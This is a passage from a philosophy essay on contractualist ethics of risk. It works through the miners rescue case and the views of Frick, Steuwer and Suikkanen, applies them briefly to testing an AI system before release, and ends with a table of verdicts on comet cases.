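With 100 miners, Gareth's complaint is the strongest whether or not the risks are independent. Frick thought ex post theorists would have to abandon him even here, but Rüger replies that they can take account of the chance that fewer than two miners would die. With a million miners and independent risks, roughly 20,000 places in the ranking have an almost full complaint. If we treat these as equal to Gareth's, the tie-breaker favours prevention. But if the danger is a single collapse, we have to rescue Gareth, even though the expected number of deaths among the other miners is 20,000.

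The safer mine would be in the interest of each of the million miners, but Gareth would die to make them slightly safer, so the defence based on a trade-off within one life does not apply. Fischer and his co-author make a similar appeal in their article for Rethink Priorities, asking readers to imagine telling a desperately poor person, who may die as a result, why money should go to reducing existential risk instead of to malaria nets. That conversation is uncomfortable to imagine, which explains some of the appeal of comparing people one at a time. But the miners could also ask for an explanation. It would be true to tell each of them that they faced only an extra 2 percent risk, but that leaves out the 20,000 expected deaths.

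### Does the number of deaths matter?

Many people will think a view must be wrong if it gives the same verdict for a hundred miners as for a million. Frick agrees that, if there are enough other miners, we should not rescue Gareth. He argues that contractualism describes only part of morality. On his view, we owe it to Gareth to rescue him, but the effects on other people's well-being can make it right, all things considered, to let him die.

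John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, also concludes that ex ante contractualism may be only part of an ethics of risk. The paradox, named after the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, is a conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John argues that the ex ante view captures our intuitions in many such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

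Rüger objects that a theory becomes hard to test if its defenders can appeal to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer. He also points out that ex post contractualists could do the same. Frick's reply has a further problem when everyone shares the risk. It lets us say that it is wrong to use the technology that cures ten thousand patients, but not that using it wrongs any of the eight billion people whose lives it endangers. This is an odd position for a contractualist, since the people at risk seem to be the ones with a grievance.

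Steuwer suggests instead that we may override contractualist verdicts when enough lives are at stake. Many philosophers who believe in rights think we may override them to avert a catastrophe, including the right not to be harmed as a mere means. Steuwer thinks this right is, if anything, harder to override than a complaint about not being saved. If averting a catastrophe can justify overriding the right, it should also justify overriding the complaint.

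He doesn't say how many lives it would take. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths, the government could release the gas over California to save Bob's leg only if the risk was below 1 in 40,000. If the gas threatened everyone on Earth, the risk would have to be below 1 in 8 million. A threshold would therefore make a shared gamble harder to justify the more people it threatened, which comparing people one at a time cannot do.

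But the threshold has to count expected deaths. If it counted only likely deaths, an improbable catastrophe would never reach it, however many people it might kill. Ex post theorists who respond to Steuwer's dilemma by denying that equal numbers of expected deaths count equally would have to let those numbers matter again at the threshold. The verdict would also change suddenly there, since Bob would keep his leg at 999 expected deaths and lose it at 1,001. Anyone who thinks catastrophes can override rights already faces this problem, so it is hardly a special objection to contractualism.

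### Counting the harm and the risk

Suikkanen tries to answer the objection within contractualism. On his mixed view, each person can object both to the harm they suffered and to the risk they lived under, and the two objections add together. He applies this to Frick's vaccine case. If the government chooses Vaccine 1, a boy called Ben faces certain paralysis and ends up with a paralysed leg. If it chooses Vaccine 2, a boy called Stephen faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of death and dies. Suikkanen argues that Ben could have the stronger complaint overall, because the risk he lived under was much more serious.

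Suikkanen gives no figures, but we can test the idea on Rüger's scale. Suppose that living under a risk adds w times the expected loss to a person's complaint. Ben's complaint is then 2 + 2w and Stephen's is 10 + 0.01w, so Ben's is stronger only if w is greater than about 4. That seems too high, because at w = 4 someone who survived a 50 percent risk of death unharmed would have a complaint of 20, about twice that of someone killed by a tiny risk. Suikkanen allows that surviving Russian roulette may give someone a much weaker complaint than being killed by it.

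The strength of an objection to risk might not be proportional to the expected loss. Suikkanen leaves this open and argues that some version of his view will match the correct verdicts, whatever they are. This protects the view from counterexamples, but we then need to know the correct verdicts before we can choose the right version.

He thinks the mixed view can explain why Gareth's rescue is right when there are 100 other miners and wrong when there are a million. Gareth can complain that he is dying and that people have broken their assurance to help him. This makes his complaint stronger than that of a miner who dies in a later accident. But a principle that required rescues even when thousands of people would die as a result would make everyone's life more dangerous, and the miners who died under it could object to that risk as well as to their deaths.

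Each miner's risk falls from 3 percent to 1 percent in both cases, so adding more miners puts more people at risk without increasing anyone's risk. Suikkanen's explanation therefore works only if the principle that covers the larger mine also exposes the same people to many other dangers.

In Gas, the mixed view makes almost no difference. Even if w is 4, each Californian's objection to living under the risk is only 0.000001. For that objection to equal Bob's complaint of 2, w would have to be about eight million.

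### A danger that is already fixed

Steuwer builds his own view on a distinction between chances and degrees of belief. Before someone tosses a fair coin, the chance of heads is one in two. After the coin has landed under the person's hand, we may still be 50 percent confident of heads, but the result is settled. The victim's fate in Dust is settled in the same way, so Steuwer's objective ex ante view treats Dust differently from Wheel.

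Steuwer argues that people whose fate is already settled are in a worse position because we can't tell them that they had a chance. In a variation on the air base example, every pilot boards a plane and nobody knows which planes have too little fuel to return. As far as anyone can tell, each pilot's risk of death is 50 percent, compared with 75 percent under the ordinary plan. Steuwer still thinks it would be wrong to send them, because half of them would have no chance of coming back.

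This matters for artificial intelligence because a system's dangerousness may be fixed before anyone releases it. Suppose a company has trained a system and there is a 1 percent probability, on the available evidence, that releasing it would kill everyone. If the danger depends on tendencies that the system acquired in training, it is more like a genetic predisposition than like the spin of a wheel. Either releasing the system is sure to kill everyone or it poses no danger at all, and the 1 percent reflects only our ignorance. (If the danger also depends on unpredictable events after release, some of the risk is still a matter of chance.)

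Steuwer does not discuss such a case. His view gives the victim in Dust a full complaint because we know that a Californian is certain to die, and we can describe her by her predisposition. With the AI system, we don't know that anyone is certain to die. Each person's complaint is 10 if the system is dangerous and 0 if it is safe, and the company does not know which. Steuwer thinks contractualism should guide choices using the evidence available, so it seems natural to weight the two possibilities by their probability on that evidence. Everyone then has a complaint of 0.1, as on Frick's view.

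A fixed danger does make investigation more important. No test could reveal where the ball in Wheel will land, but one might reveal whether a trained system is dangerous. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that Teresa should get the missing information if she can do so easily and without sacrificing anything. If she doesn't, she can't justify a bad result by saying that the boys' guardians knew as little as she did.

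Suppose a test would detect nine out of ten dangerous systems and never fail a safe one. Testing before release would reduce everyone's risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, so each person has a complaint of 0.09 against skipping the test. If the only cost is a short delay in getting a slightly better product, the company must run the test. But if a patient would die during the delay, a strict comparison of individual complaints could still favour immediate release.

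### Verdicts on the comet cases

The table shows whether each view lets the government use the California option to spare Bob's leg. Frick's and Steuwer's ex ante views permit both Gas and Guns, which have the same expected number of deaths, so permitting Gas is not lenient. The verdicts leave aside any threshold and any principle from outside contractualism. Suikkanen does not discuss these cases, so his row assumes that we discount an uncertain harm by its probability and measure risk by how often people generally end up in each position.

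| View | Dust | Wheel | Guns | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick: each person's risk, given what officials know | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Steuwer: each person's objective risk | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Reibetanz: full complaint only if harm is certain | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Otsuka: chance that someone is harmed | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
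| Rüger: expected strongest complaint | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Suikkanen: harm and risk together | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Otsuka: expected number harmed | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Zameska: chance that the standpoint is occupied | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Complaint only if the harm occurs | Forbids | Forbids | No answer beforehand | No answer beforehand |
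| Utilitarianism: total expected loss | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
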